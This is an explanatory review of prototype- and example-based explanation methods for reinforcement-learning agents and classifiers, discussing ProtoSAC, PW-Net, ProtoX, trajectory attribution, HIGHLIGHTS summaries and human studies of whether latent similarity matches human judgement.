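ProtoSAC, the agent in *This State Looks Like That*, also learns without a black box to copy. The work, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, builds prototypes into soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method that rewards an agent for keeping its actions varied as well as for doing the task. Each prototype's distribution of actions is Gaussian, a bell curve with a centre and a spread. The agent mixes these distributions according to how similar the present state is to each prototype. The usual formula for such a mixture is:

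$$\pi(a\mid s)=\sum_k \omega_k(s)\,\mathcal{N}(a;\mu_k,\Sigma_k)$$

The share $\omega_k$ grows with similarity, while $\mu_k$ and $\Sigma_k$ give the centre and spread of prototype $k$'s actions.

Drawing an action from a mixture of prototypes can give a quite different result from averaging them. Suppose a car faces an obstacle, and its situation is equally similar to two prototypes, one with steering around −0.8 and the other around +0.8. Averaging the two gives zero, and the car hits the obstacle. If the car draws from the mixture, it will usually swerve to one side. The explanation then needs to include which prototype the action came from, because the similarities alone don't determine it.

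The spread is also useful, because a narrow one suggests that the action has to be precise in that kind of state. A wide spread might mean that precision matters little there, but SAC's reward for variety also encourages wide spreads.

ProtoSAC matched the performance of ordinary SAC on eight control tasks, from balancing a pendulum to landing a lunar module. This is the strongest sign so far that an agent can learn with prototypes without losing reward. But its prototypes are learned clusters, so Akrour and colleagues' finding about impossible bodies is a reason to check that each one represents a state that can occur.

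### How many prototypes?

Akrour and colleagues' work shows the clearest conflict between performance and readability. They used 5 to 20 prototypes on the easier tasks and 10 to 40 on the harder ones, and performance generally approached that of neural networks as the number of prototypes grew. On every task, both PPO and TRPO outperformed the policies with the small prototype sets that they found easiest to inspect.

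More prototypes don't always help, as Vamshi and Yang found in Pong. With clustered starting values, the Car Racing reward for Shared-PW-Net barely changed between four and eight prototypes, and in Pong there was no steady trend between six and ten. The agents in these tests already had a trained encoder, so there was less left to learn when training the prototypes.

An agent may also rely on only some of its prototypes, which leaves a person fewer to read. Akrour and colleagues trained a one-legged hopping robot with ten prototypes, but it relied on only three. One pushed it off the ground, one turned the ankle in the air, and one handled the landing. To show what each did, the researchers placed the robot in the prototype state, ran the attached action for five time steps and recorded a short animation. Played in order, the three clips show fairly clearly how the robot hops.

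But when they trained with so few prototypes from the start, the robot could at best keep its balance. It apparently needed extra prototypes to find a good way of moving. They therefore trained with ten and removed the redundant ones by hand for their analysis. Anyone who wanted to use the smaller set as the policy would have to check that the robot could still hop.

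## Does it matter whether the case is found before or after the decision?

PW-Net computes its steering partly from the similarity between the current bend and a stored one. Another program could let an ordinary network steer and then search an archive for a bend that looks similar. Both cars might show a passenger the same picture and caption. An engineer can tell them apart by swapping the stored bend for a different one and checking whether the steering changes.

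At the earlier bend, PW-Net steered at 0.92 because its similarity was 2.30 to the stored right turn and 0.68 to the stored left turn. If the engineer replaces the stored right turn with one less like the present bend, at a squared distance of 1, the similarity falls to 0.68, the two contributions cancel out, and the car drives straight on. In the car with the archive, the engineer can delete the picture on the screen and the network still steers at 0.92. The screen then shows the next most similar bend.

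The order matters to anyone who wants to correct a mistake. If the stored right turn is a bad example, replacing it changes how the first car drives, but only what the passenger sees in the second.

The swap has to change the data used in the calculation. PW-Net compares states with lists of numbers that it saved after training, so replacing only the image on the screen would have no effect in either car. An unchanged action doesn't prove that an explanation is post hoc, because another stored case may support the same action. It is safer to look at the scores behind the action or to swap several cases at once. A reader who can't run the program can find the formula that produces the action and check whether it includes the similarity. A language model that reads old cases in its prompt has no such formula, so someone has to change the cases and repeat the decision many times.

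### A network that copies the agent

ProtoX, the program that explained Mario's jumps, is post hoc because it is a separate network that Ragodos and colleagues trained to imitate a finished agent. Swapping one of ProtoX's prototypes can change the action it predicts, but not what the agent does.

ProtoX learns from 30,000 recorded states and the action the agent took in each. It doesn't need the game or the agent's network, so it could explain an agent whose owner refuses to share the code.

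Its encoder first learns which states look alike. Nobody has labelled the images as similar or different, so Ragodos and colleagues use time and the agent's actions as a substitute. Each training example has four states. The first, $s$, is the starting point. The second, $s^+$, comes from nearly the same moment and has the same action. The third, $s^-$, is also close in time but has a different action, and the fourth, $s^{--}$, comes from a distant part of the game. With $d$ as the squared distance between two latent representations, training reduces

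$$L=\max\big(d(s,s^+)-d(s,s^-)+m_1,\,0\big)+\max\big(d(s,s^+)-d(s^-,s^{--})+m_2,\,0\big)$$

The margins $m_1$ and $m_2$ set how large the gaps should be. If $m_1$ is 1 and the first two distances are 0.5 and 1.2, the first term is 0.3, so training keeps pushing $s^-$ away until it is at least 1.5 from $s$. The agent's actions affect this loss, so even the "visual" similarity depends partly on them.

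This encoder groups scenes of Mario jumping over a hole with other scenes of the same jump. The match between a hole and a green pipe comes from a linear layer, $A$, which Ragodos and colleagues add after freezing the encoder. This layer can move scenes closer together when they call for the same action. A penalty on $\|A^\top A-I\|^2$ limits how much the layer changes the distances between scenes, which stay the same when $A^\top A$ equals the identity matrix $I$.

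ProtoX then compares the state $x$ with its prototypes $p_k$ and adds up the evidence for each action $a$:

$$e^a(x)=\sum_k w_k^a\,\exp\big(-0.05\,\|A f(x)-p_k\|\big)$$

Here $f$ is the encoder and $w_k^a$ is the weight of the link between prototype $k$ and action $a$. The similarity is 1 for a perfect match, 0.61 at a distance of 10 and 0.05 at a distance of 60. Since the similarity cannot exceed 1, the evidence of 27.8 for running and jumping in front of the pipe requires large weights.

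A prototype's weight may be large partly because ProtoX merged many duplicates into it. ProtoX learns the prototypes during training and replaces each one with the nearest real state every 25 epochs. Many end up at the same state, and ProtoX merges these duplicates and combines their weights. In the first level of Super Mario Bros., this reduced 350 prototypes to 17.

Ragodos and colleagues measured how often ProtoX chose the agent's action, and compared it with an ordinary image network trained on the same recordings. They also looked separately at the moments when the agent switched to a new action:

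| Game | ProtoX, all states | Ordinary network, all states | ProtoX, at switches | Ordinary network, at switches | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 95% | 95% | 84% | 80% | 33 |
| Seaquest | 96% | 98% | 87% | 99% | 42 |
| Mario, level 1-1 | 93% | 99% | 94% | 97% | 17 |
| Mario, level 8-3 | 95% | 99% | 89% | 99% | 12 |

The moments when the agent changes its action are a harder test, because consecutive frames look almost the same and a copy can often score well by repeating the last action. In Seaquest, ProtoX gets 13% of these changes wrong, compared with 1% for the ordinary network, so using prototypes seems to reduce accuracy at the moments people are most likely to ask about.

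A display could detect these errors by comparing ProtoX's action with the agent's, and show nothing when they differ. It can't detect cases where both choose to jump for different reasons. ProtoX shows which familiar situations would account for the action if the agent worked by comparing prototypes.

### Neighbours from the training data

A program can look inside the original network and find the training examples it treats most like the present one, instead of training another network to imitate it. Kenny and Keane introduced a general version of this method in 2019, as *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (2021) recounts. They pair a neural network with a case-based "twin" that retrieves examples to explain the network's answers. *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI* (2019) reports that their literature review found 21 earlier pairs, including work by a Korean group and, in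 the mid-2000s, an Irish one.

Most such methods compare the network's activations, which are the numbers its units produce. Kenny and Keane first multiply each activation by the weight that connects it to the predicted answer. Suppose the last layer uses two activations, with weights of 3 and 0.1 for the predicted answer. The new image has activations (2, 1), and two training images have (2, 5) and (1, 1). Before multiplication, the second training image is closer to the new image, at a distance of 1 compared with 4 for the first. But the first matches the new image on the activation that largely decided the answer. After multiplication, the new image becomes (6, 0.1) and the training images become (6, 0.5) and (3, 0.1), so the first is closer, at a distance of 0.4 compared with 3.

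This kind of explanation can help a developer find faulty data. In an example from *How Case Based Reasoning Explained Neural Networks* (2019), a network misclassifies a handwritten 6 as a 0. The twin retrieves training images that look like a 6 but are labeled "0", which suggests that wrong labels caused the mistake.

The twin retrieves the training images that the network treats most like the misread 6, but this doesn't show that they caused the mistake. If the developer deletes them from the twin's archive, the network still reads the 6 as a 0. To find out whether they caused it, the developer would have to retrain the network without them.

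### Tracing an action back to training

Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, did retrain the agent. They studied agents that learn only from a fixed set of recorded trajectories, which are sequences of states, actions and rewards. They wanted to find the smallest set of trajectories whose removal from training changes the agent's action in a given state. Testing every possible set would have taken far too long, so they grouped the trajectories first.

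A sequence model converts each trajectory into a list of numbers, and a clustering algorithm sorts the lists into groups. In Seaquest, one group contains scenes of the submarine refilling its oxygen. For each group, the researchers train another agent on all the data outside that group, with the same settings and starting weights. To explain an action, they compare it with the actions these agents would take in the same state, and pick the group whose removal changes the action most. If several groups tie, they pick the one whose removal least changes a numerical summary of the whole data set. The person then sees the three trajectories from that group that best match the present situation.

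In a small grid-world, the method attributed a move to the right to three trajectories, including one far from the agent's present position. A trajectory can influence an action without resembling the agent's situation, because learning about a distant goal or hazard changes the value of every route towards it. Unlike a twin, the method therefore identifies which past experience taught the agent to act as it did. Deleting the recorded trajectories would change the agent's action only if the agent were trained again without them.

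The grid-world results are easier to believe than those from Seaquest. In the grid-world, removing one of the ten groups changed the action in 2% to 14% of states, so it makes sense to ask which group mattered. In Seaquest, removing any one of the eight groups changed the action in 90% to 94% of states. Retraining on all the data with different starting weights would be a useful comparison. If that also changed nearly every action, the removed recordings would explain very little.

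The Seaquest attributions also follow the tie-breaking rule closely. The two groups whose removal changed the data summary least together received 57% of the attributions. When either group was removed, the retrained agent's estimated future reward was slightly higher than the original's, so these were probably not the experiences the agent depended on most.

Deshmukh and colleagues also asked ten people who knew the grid-world well which trajectory best explained an action. The participants chose the attributed one 70% of the time. Deshmukh and colleagues interpret the other 30% as people failing to identify what influenced the agent, but this assumes that the attribution was right. Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024) repeated the work in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories* and found that the main claims held only in part, mostly in the grid-world. They couldn't confirm the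 result about human judgement.

Another difficulty is that one long trajectory may contain several behaviours, such as a submarine fighting, collecting divers and then surfacing. *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Rishav, Nath and colleagues, 2025) divides recordings into segments that each show one behaviour and attributes actions to those segments. Deshmukh and colleagues had already cut their Seaquest recordings into 30-step pieces, but a fixed length can still split a behaviour or combine two.

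### Which policy is driving?

PW-Net is harder to classify than ProtoX or a twin. Like them, it starts from a finished agent, but it can then select the actions itself. Kenny and colleagues classify it as interpretable by design, while Vamshi and Yang classify it as post hoc. But Vamshi and Yang also describe prototype-based networks in general as interpretable by design.

We can settle the disagreement by asking which policy controls the car. Suppose one manufacturer installs PW-Net as the driver. Its prototypes help set the steering, so its explanation is built-in. Another manufacturer keeps the original network in control, perhaps because it has already passed the safety tests, and runs PW-Net alongside it to produce pictures for the screen. Although the two copies of PW-Net are identical, swapping a prototype in the second car doesn't change the steering, and the explanation only approximates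 how the original network decides.

The effect of disagreement between the wrapper and the original agent depends on how the wrapper is used. In the Pong test by Borzillo and colleagues, PW-Net chose the original agent's action in about 89% of states. Running alongside the original, it would therefore explain an action the agent hadn't taken in about 11% of states. If PW-Net played the game itself, its explanations would always fit its own actions.

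Vamshi and Yang consider it an advantage that PW-Net can avoid "completely mimicking" the original agent, and in Pong their version scored higher than the agent it copied. A higher score is useful when the wrapper plays in place of the original, but each difference in behaviour makes the wrapper less accurate as an explanation of the original.

ProtoX's explanations could also become built-in if it played Mario itself, because its weighted sum would then choose the jumps. But Ragodos and colleagues weren't aiming for good play and measured only its agreement with recorded actions, so it could score much worse than the agent. ProtoSAC avoids this problem because it learns with prototypes from the start instead of imitating another agent.

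If the wrapper drives the car, it is a new policy. Tests of the original car therefore don't show that the wrapped car is safe, even if the two steer almost identically on the recordings.

### How small errors can grow

Even if a copy chooses a different action from the original in only 1% of recorded states, a single mistake can take the car towards grass that appears nowhere in the recordings, where the copy is more likely to make another mistake.

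In the worst case, the copy never recovers from its first mistake, and every later action is wrong. Over 100 steps, the expected number of wrong actions is then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\big(1-0.99^t\big)\approx 37$$

If the copy recovers immediately each time, the expected number is 1. Real tasks usually fall between the two. PW-Net earned about as much reward as the original in Car Racing, so its errors can't have grown this much there.

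Vincze, Ferrarotti and colleagues (2024), in *SMoSE*, argue that such growing differences make local explanations less meaningful, citing Akrour and colleagues. They conclude that agents benefit more from policies that people can read directly than from post hoc explanations. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and how far it applies depends on what is choosing the agent's actions.

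When the original drives and the copy only explains, the original's actions determine the next state, so a mistake by the copy briefly affects the screen but doesn't move the car. The 93% to 96% agreement that Ragodos and colleagues measured is therefore a reasonable estimate for ProtoX in this role, as long as the agent keeps meeting the kinds of states in the recordings. A new type of track could lower the agreement even without drift. Errors can build up if someone uses the copy to predict a whole manoeuvre, because the copy then has to continue from the results of its own predicted actions.

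When the wrapper drives, its errors can build up without making its explanations less faithful. If PW-Net reaches the grass and accelerates because the scene resembles a stored straight road, the explanation correctly describes how it chose a bad action, and an engineer could learn from that. A post hoc explanation might be more reassuring but less useful. Vincze and colleagues warn that when an agent has learned the wrong goal, post hoc methods can mislead observers into thinking it acts for the right reasons.

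### Letting the examples vote

Su, Li and Lease (2023), in *Wrapper Boxes*, also replace the final layer of language models that classify text, for example as toxic or harmless. They keep the trained model's internal representation of a sentence and use a simple method to predict the label from the training examples. In the nearest-neighbour version, the program finds the most similar training sentences and outputs their majority label.

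They state that the explanation applies to this new classifier and not to the original model. The same distinction settles the dispute about PW-Net. The classifier's final step is a vote among stored sentences, so a list of every sentence that voted explains that step completely. If 20 sentences vote and the screen shows only three, the explanation is easier to read but leaves out part of the decision.

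Replacing the final layer with nearest neighbours never changed accuracy by more than one percentage point across three language models and two tasks. The second task was to judge how two sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. The kinds of errors could still change. With one model, DeBERTa, the share of toxic statements that the classifier caught fell from 73.9% to 68.3%, while a larger share of the statements it flagged were toxic. A website that switched to the wrapper would get explanations it could check, but would miss more abuse.

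Su and colleagues then ran a version of the swap test, looking for a set of training examples whose removal would change each decision. With nearest neighbours they always found one, but the median set contained 211 examples for toxic language and about 78 for the other task. When one neighbour is removed, the next nearest takes its place and often has the same label. Someone who removed a single example and saw no change could therefore wrongly conclude that the examples had no influence.

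For comparison, Su and colleagues tested a method that estimates which examples influenced a simple linear classifier. On the sentence-pair task, it proposed a set of examples for about 90% of the inputs, but removing the set and retraining changed the answer for only 0.4%. They think the method is better suited to tasks with two possible answers, and this task has more. Even so, the result is a reason to test any list of "influential" examples.

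Even the nearest-neighbour result is limited, because Su and colleagues removed training examples without retraining the language model, which had learned its representations from all of them. The removed sentences no longer voted, but they still affected which other sentences counted as similar. A full test would also retrain the language model without them, as Deshmukh and colleagues retrained their agents.

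The same design can control an agent. Ragodos and colleagues mention VINN, which learns a representation of images and then predicts an action from the nearest recorded images. Its designers didn't intend it as an explainer, but the recorded images determine its action, so it would pass the swap test. Unlike a text classifier, it would also have to handle the states that its own mistakes lead to.

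## How does explaining one action differ from explaining the whole policy?

A passenger whose car has just braked wants an explanation of that one action, while an inspector who has to approve the car wants to know how it will behave at bends it hasn't reached yet. The same prototypes can help both people, but each needs different information about the prototypes.

A passenger who wants to know why a self-driving car braked needs a local explanation, which lists the stored cases that contributed most to the braking and changes from moment to moment. An inspector assessing the car's whole policy needs a global explanation, such as the full set of prototypes with their controls, which stays the same for the whole drive. If an agent has too many cases to show, or has none because it is an ordinary neural network, a designer can show selected examples of its behaviour instead.

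Local explanations, which cover one action, and global explanations, which cover the whole policy, can't replace each other. Huber, Weitz and colleagues point out in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* that a local explanation gives no information about how the agent acts in other situations. Recordings of the agent in many situations show its strategy, but not what information it used to choose each action.

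### Why the pictures don't give the action

Suppose the inspector has memorised the racing car's prototypes and wants to predict its steering at a new bend. The PW-Net car in the earlier example steered at 0.92, almost fully right, because the bend was closer to the stored right turn than to the stored left turn. A second car with the same pictures and weights, but with projection networks that swap the two distances, would steer at −0.92, almost fully left.

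The weights also affect the steering. If the left turn's weight were −3 instead of −1, the first car would steer at only 0.25. A designer can easily print the weights next to the pictures, but the similarity function includes the encoder and the projections, with all their learned numbers, so an inspector without a computer has to judge by eye which bends are alike.

*Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz et al., 2019) measured how well people predict an agent's choices from examples alone. In one task, 72 people saw 12 examples from a simulation of HIV treatment. Each example showed six blood-test levels as a bar chart, along with the treatment the agent chose. The participants then predicted which of four treatments the agent would choose in nine new situations. Those who saw examples selected to support prediction by similarity were right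 45% of the time, compared with 33% for those who saw examples selected to reveal the agent's goal and 25% expected from guessing. A program that applied a fixed similarity rule to the similarity-based examples got six of the nine right.

Most participants said they compared the new charts with the examples, but some compared bar heights and others compared the chart's overall shape. Two people could therefore see the same examples and predict different treatments. The agent in this study didn't itself decide by similarity, so the result is only indirect evidence about prototype agents.

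In another task, an agent moved around a grid of coloured squares. The 20 people who said they worked out its goal predicted 66% of its moves, compared with 27% for the 11 who said they relied on similar examples. People chose their own methods, so the first group may have been better at the task anyway. Still, when an agent has a simple goal, stating the goal may be a better global explanation than any set of cases.

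### Scenarios for the policy, similarities for the action

In *Scenario-Guided Temporal Prototypes in Reinforcement Learning*, Dobravec and Žabkar build both kinds of explanation from one set of recordings. Their method has four steps:

1. They let a trained agent act, record its latent representations and actions, and cut the recordings into overlapping windows. In Car Racing, each window is 100 steps long.
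2. The clustering algorithm k-means sorts the windows into a few groups, called scenarios.
3. The real window nearest to the centre of each group becomes its prototype.
4. They train a new policy to imitate the original. It compares the most recent 100 steps with each prototype, using PW-Net's similarity formula, and adds up the weighted similarities to get the action.

These scenarios are stretches of time, so they show movement, whereas ProtoX groups single moments.

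To choose the number of scenarios, Dobravec and Žabkar measured the distances between windows in each group using dynamic time warping, which can stretch or shrink a sequence in time so that a slow left turn matches a fast one. They looked for the smallest number that clearly reduced these distances, gave stable groups and produced scenarios people could interpret.

The Car Racing example has two prototypes, a clip of a left turn and a clip of forward driving, which represent the scenarios of turning and driving straight. The global explanation consists of these clips and the average steering, gas and braking in the 25 windows most similar to each. The local explanation is how similar the last 100 steps are to each clip. A passenger would find the local explanation of a right turn hard to follow, because neither clip shows one and the policy has to produce the steering from similarity to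 a left turn and to driving straight.

On new recordings, the new policy's actions differed from the original's by about 0.09 per step and control (root mean squared error). That is 4.5% of the full range for steering and 9% for gas and braking. But an average this small can include serious mistakes. A copy that matched the original perfectly in 99% of steps and was off by 0.9 in the rest would have the same error, and that 1% could be the moments before a crash. Dobravec and Žabkar report no Car Racing reward for the new policy, so these figures don't show how well it drives.

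They do report rewards for their other test, a simulation of a real electricity network in Slovenia. Every 15 minutes, the agent adjusts the solar panels and batteries of seven customers to keep the voltage within 5% of its nominal level. A window of 96 steps covers a whole day. Here they chose three scenarios: low demand with near-normal voltage, ordinary variable daytime operation, and strong sun with high voltage, especially at the ends of the lines. These are the results from 20 simulated days:

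| Policy | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Worst day | Best day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 221.80 | 12.60 | 201.00 | 257.50 |
| PW-Net | 220.67 | 17.89 | 185.80 | 249.50 |
| Scenario prototypes | 211.47 | 14.60 | 168.40 | 231.80 |

The scenario prototypes lowered the mean reward by about 5%. This drop is probably real, since it is more than twice its standard error. The reward on the worst day was 16% lower than on the original's worst day, though one day is weak evidence. PW-Net lost almost no reward, so the loss may come from using whole days as prototypes, or from having only three of them.

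Experts at Elektro Gorenjska, which operates the network, confirmed that the explanations matched their intuition about typical conditions and the right responses to them. The check was informal, and the company is one of the two institutions behind the paper. Recognizing a typical day is also easier than predicting what the agent will do on an unusual one.

The two levels explain different agents, because the scenarios summarize recordings of the original agent while the similarities explain the actions of its copy. A global explanation of the copy would require recording the copy's own driving and clustering those recordings.

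The policy also doesn't use the scenarios directly to choose an action. Dobravec and Žabkar use them only to select prototypes, and the policy then combines the current state's similarities to all the prototypes. It never classifies the car as being "in the turning scenario", so an on-screen message saying so would describe a step that doesn't exist.

### What clustering leaves out

Clustering favours frequent behaviour. Suppose a program places 1,000 windows along a line according to how the car moves, with 600 straights at 0, 390 ordinary turns at 10 and 10 skids at 20. With two clusters, k-means puts the straights in one and everything else in the other. The second cluster's centre is at 10.25, so its prototype, the real window nearest the centre, is an ordinary turn, and neither prototype shows a skid. A third cluster would catch the skids here, but real turns vary, so with real data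 it might separate gentle turns from tight ones instead.

When the car skids, the policy still has to choose an action based on how similar the situation is to a straight and to a turn, and the explanation can include only those two similarities.

Dobravec and Žabkar's check on their prototypes has the same bias. They measure the distance from each prototype to its 25 nearest windows and treat a small distance as a good sign, because it means the behaviour is common. A skid would do badly on this check because the example has only nine other skids, so at least 16 of its 25 nearest windows would show something else.

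They acknowledge that their method doesn't select rare but critical states, and write that such events may need extra safeguards or deliberately added prototypes.

### Selecting the moments that matter

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, select states by how much depends on the agent's choice. Their algorithm uses the agent's Q-values. $Q(s,a)$ is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its usual policy. The importance of a state is the difference between its best and worst actions:

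$$I(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

On an empty straight, a car's expected score might be 50 points if it keeps its speed and 48 if it slows down, for an importance of 2. Just before a tight bend, its expected score might be 50 if it brakes and −100 if it accelerates, for an importance of 150. The bend would be chosen for the summary before the straight, even if the car met a thousand straights for every such bend.

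In Amir and Amir's experiments, the algorithm ran 50 simulations and kept the five most important moments, each in a clip of 40 states. All five clips could show the same kind of danger, so Amir and Amir also made HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which compares each new state only with the most similar one already in the summary, so that a tight bend can replace another tight bend but not a skid.

These clips are a post hoc, global explanation, and a viewer has to work out the agent's strategy from them. Unlike the prototypes in Dobravec and Žabkar's policy, they have no effect on what the agent does.

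Amir and Amir tested the clips with agents that had trained on Ms. Pac-Man for 200, 400 or 2,000 rounds. In the first experiment, 40 people watched summaries of two agents at a time and chose one to play for them, earning a small bonus if they picked the better player. The odds of a correct choice were about 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips. For example, if people chose correctly 60% of the time with random clips, they would do so 78% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS. The odds were 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of play. Those early clips misled people about the best agent, probably because that agent took more risks early on.

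In the second experiment, with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV did better than the basic version when the two agents were closest in skill. But across both experiments, people's confidence didn't reliably follow their accuracy. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers may think a short summary is enough because they don't know what it omits.

Huber and colleagues compared frequent and important moments more directly, using neural-network agents and 133 participants. Some people saw clips of situations the agent was likely to meet, and others saw clips of important moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. Half of each group also saw a heat map of what the agent attended to. The important moments helped people identify what mattered to an agent's strategy, and without heat maps they also helped people choose the better agent. The heat maps made no significant difference. Huber and colleagues add that researchers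 studying local explanations must decide which moments to explain, and usually don't discuss this global choice. An explanation that looks good in such a study may owe some of its success to the moments chosen.

Showing important states can also mislead. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents may act alike in their most important states even though one is far better overall, so it selects states where the agents disagree.

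Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, found that showing a mix of frequent and rare situations can work better than showing only one kind. They analysed the answers of 77 people who watched clips of agents playing Frogger, a game about crossing a road and a river. One agent could see cars from far away and was too cautious. The researchers compared where people thought this agent needed practice with where it died, scoring the difference from 0 (a perfect match) to 1. The score was 0.16 with four clips of frequent situations, 0.75 with four clips of rare situations, and 0.04 with two of each.

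Clips of only difficult or uncertain moments made the best agent look worse than it was. More variety didn't always help, since people who saw one clip of each of six types were the least confident and often misjudged the agents. Sequeira and Gervasio compared many kinds of summary, so the exact ranking may be partly due to chance, but an even split between frequent and rare moments did reasonably well overall.

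### A short list or a complete one

An inspector can remember five clips but not five thousand. The car's dangerous failures may be missing from the five, for two reasons.

HIGHLIGHTS summarizes a policy by choosing moments from simulations, so one reason it can miss a failure is that the failure may never occur in them. If a car crashes in one run out of 1,000, the chance of seeing a crash in 50 runs is about 5%. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) argues that ordinary testing is very inefficient at finding rare catastrophic failures and can create a false sense of safety. It recommends searching for failures deliberately.

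A summary can also miss a danger because the agent may not recognize it. HIGHLIGHTS measures importance using the agent's own Q-values. A car that hasn't learned that ice is slippery may expect about 50 points whether it brakes early or late, so HIGHLIGHTS gives the icy bend a low importance and leaves it out of the summary. Amir and Amir acknowledge this limit for poorly trained agents, which are the ones an inspector most needs to catch.

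Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, hope that people will notice when a list of critical situations leaves one out. If a self-driving car's list doesn't include red lights, a user should refuse to ride in the car. They tested this with 72 people, using made-up lists for a program that plays Pong. People trusted the program significantly less when the list showed a wrong action, but not when it lacked a critical situation. With only about 12 people in each group, the study could have missed a small effect. Even so, a mistake on the screen is easier to notice than a missing situation.

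A text summary can draw on more behaviour than a person has time to watch. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) converted 50 recorded episodes into words and had a language model describe the agent's habits, such as following the wall on its right. Of 192 participants, 75.5% preferred the text to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, but the text didn't make them significantly better at recognizing which agent it described. Text can also describe things the agent didn't do, whereas even an unrepresentative clip shows real behaviour. One summary stated that an agent often checked for walls, and none of the experts who reviewed the summary agreed.

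Adding a missing case to a HIGHLIGHTS summary means adding a clip, which takes a few seconds to watch and doesn't change how the car drives. In Dobravec and Žabkar's policy, an added prototype becomes part of the calculation, so someone has to retrain the policy and test the car again. The manufacturer could instead keep the few prototypes that drive the car and give the inspector a separate collection of known failures. That collection can grow without affecting the steering, but as it grows, people will remember a smaller share of it when the car starts to skid.

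## Does the agent judge similarity as a person would?

When a screen shows a stored bend beside the present one, the passenger compares two pictures, but the agent has compared two latent representations. The passenger will probably conclude that the car braked because both bends are tight. However, the encoder may have mainly registered the speed indicator at the bottom of the image, which showed that the car was going fast in both. "This bend resembles that one" would then be a faithful explanation, because the similarity did cause the braking, but it would still mislead the passenger. They would expect the car to brake at the next tight bend even if it was going slowly, and it might not.

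In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) raise this objection against prototype networks in general. Two images can have similar latent representations without sharing any feature a person would recognize. They argue that a prototype explanation works only if the network represents two image patches similarly exactly when a person would find them similar. Otherwise, the person would have to interpret the latent representations to understand the match, which nobody can do.

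Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, especially ProtoPNet, the bird classifier whose similarity formula PW-Net borrowed. These classifiers compare parts of photographs, while PW-Net compares whole states with prototypes that people may have picked. The evidence therefore shows what can go wrong with latent similarity, but not how often it goes wrong in agents.

### Altering the photographs

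In their first experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues took photographs that ProtoPNet classified correctly and where its matches made sense, such as a bird's head matched to a stored head. They then changed the pixels by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255 so that the stored head would match somewhere else, such as the bird's stomach. People can't see the difference, and in the examples shown the network still classified the species correctly. The researchers tried this with the five best-matching prototypes in each of 200 photographs. At least one match moved in 99.5% of the photographs with one network and 93.0% with another.

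Noise this precise doesn't arise by accident, and moving one match out of five is an easy test to pass. The experiment shows that absurd matches are possible, not that they are common. Training the networks on deliberately altered images cut the success rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but it also cut accuracy on ordinary photographs from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8%.

In the second experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues applied JPEG compression, which leaves faint traces in an image, to the photographs of 100 of the 200 bird species and trained three networks on the resulting data set. This is closer to what might happen in practice, since a data set collected from two sources could easily have such a flaw. The networks scored 80% to 82% on test photographs with the same pattern of compression, but only 45% to 50% on the uncompressed originals. Since only half the species differed between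 the two tests, accuracy on those species must have fallen by roughly 63 to 72 percentage points.

The networks had partly learned to recognize the compression. But their explanations showed a piece of one bird next to a piece of another, so a reader would have assumed that the match was based on the birds. An agent could learn to use a similar clue if most of its recordings of braking came from one camera. When Hoffmann and colleagues compressed training photographs of all species at random, accuracy was about the same on both kinds of test image (75% to 78%) and the similarities became less erratic, but a designer would have to suspect the clue before trying this.

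### Asking people about the matches

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) had 50 people per study rate how similar the matched image parts looked. For ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, people's ratings had almost no correlation with the network's scores (0.06). For ProtoPNet, two rank correlations were −0.25 and −0.52, neither statistically significant. The reported p-values are consistent with about ten data points, so that test could have detected only a strong relationship.

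The ProtoTree result also needs some caution. *This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of these networks, reproduces an example in which ProtoTree gives scores between 0.960 and 0.993 to matches that may look quite dissimilar to a person. If most of the rated matches had scores in such a narrow range, that would partly explain a low correlation. Even so, the survey describes the gap between human and computed similarity as unresolved.

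Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, asked simpler questions about more networks. Participants first judged whether the marked part of a prototype was a good reason for naming the animal or car. In a second test, with 1,984 comparisons, participants judged whether a prototype and the region it matched showed similar things.

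| Network | Prototypes people accepted | Matches people found similar |
|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95% | 43% |
| ProtoTree | 90% | 35% |
| ProtoPNet | 66% | 40% |
| ProtoPool | 61% | 32% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60% | 35% |
| SPARROW | 52% | 37% |

TesNet's prototypes were nearly always acceptable, but fewer than half of its matches were. This matters for PW-Net because picking clear pictures by hand improves the prototypes but not the matches. A passenger may understand the stored picture of a left turn and still not see why the current scene matches it.

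People can sometimes predict a network's answer without seeing the resemblance. Davoodi and colleagues also showed participants ten prototypes for an image, each with a species number and the strength of its match. In cases where those ten prototypes were enough to reproduce ProtoPNet's answer, participants guessed it 96% of the time. They could have done this by following the numbers, so their success doesn't show that they understood the matches.

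Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, found a similar contrast with a game of "Guess who?". Fifteen people saw the prototypes for a class and had to identify it from ten everyday classes. They were right 98% of the time with ProtoPNet and 55% with ProtoTree. Yet only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's counted as totally useful for identifying the class. One picture of a whole snowmobile is enough to identify the class, even if several others show only the background. ProtoPNet also matched the snowmobile class's prototype of skis to wheels, tracks and even whole vehicles in new photographs.

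### One prototype with several meanings

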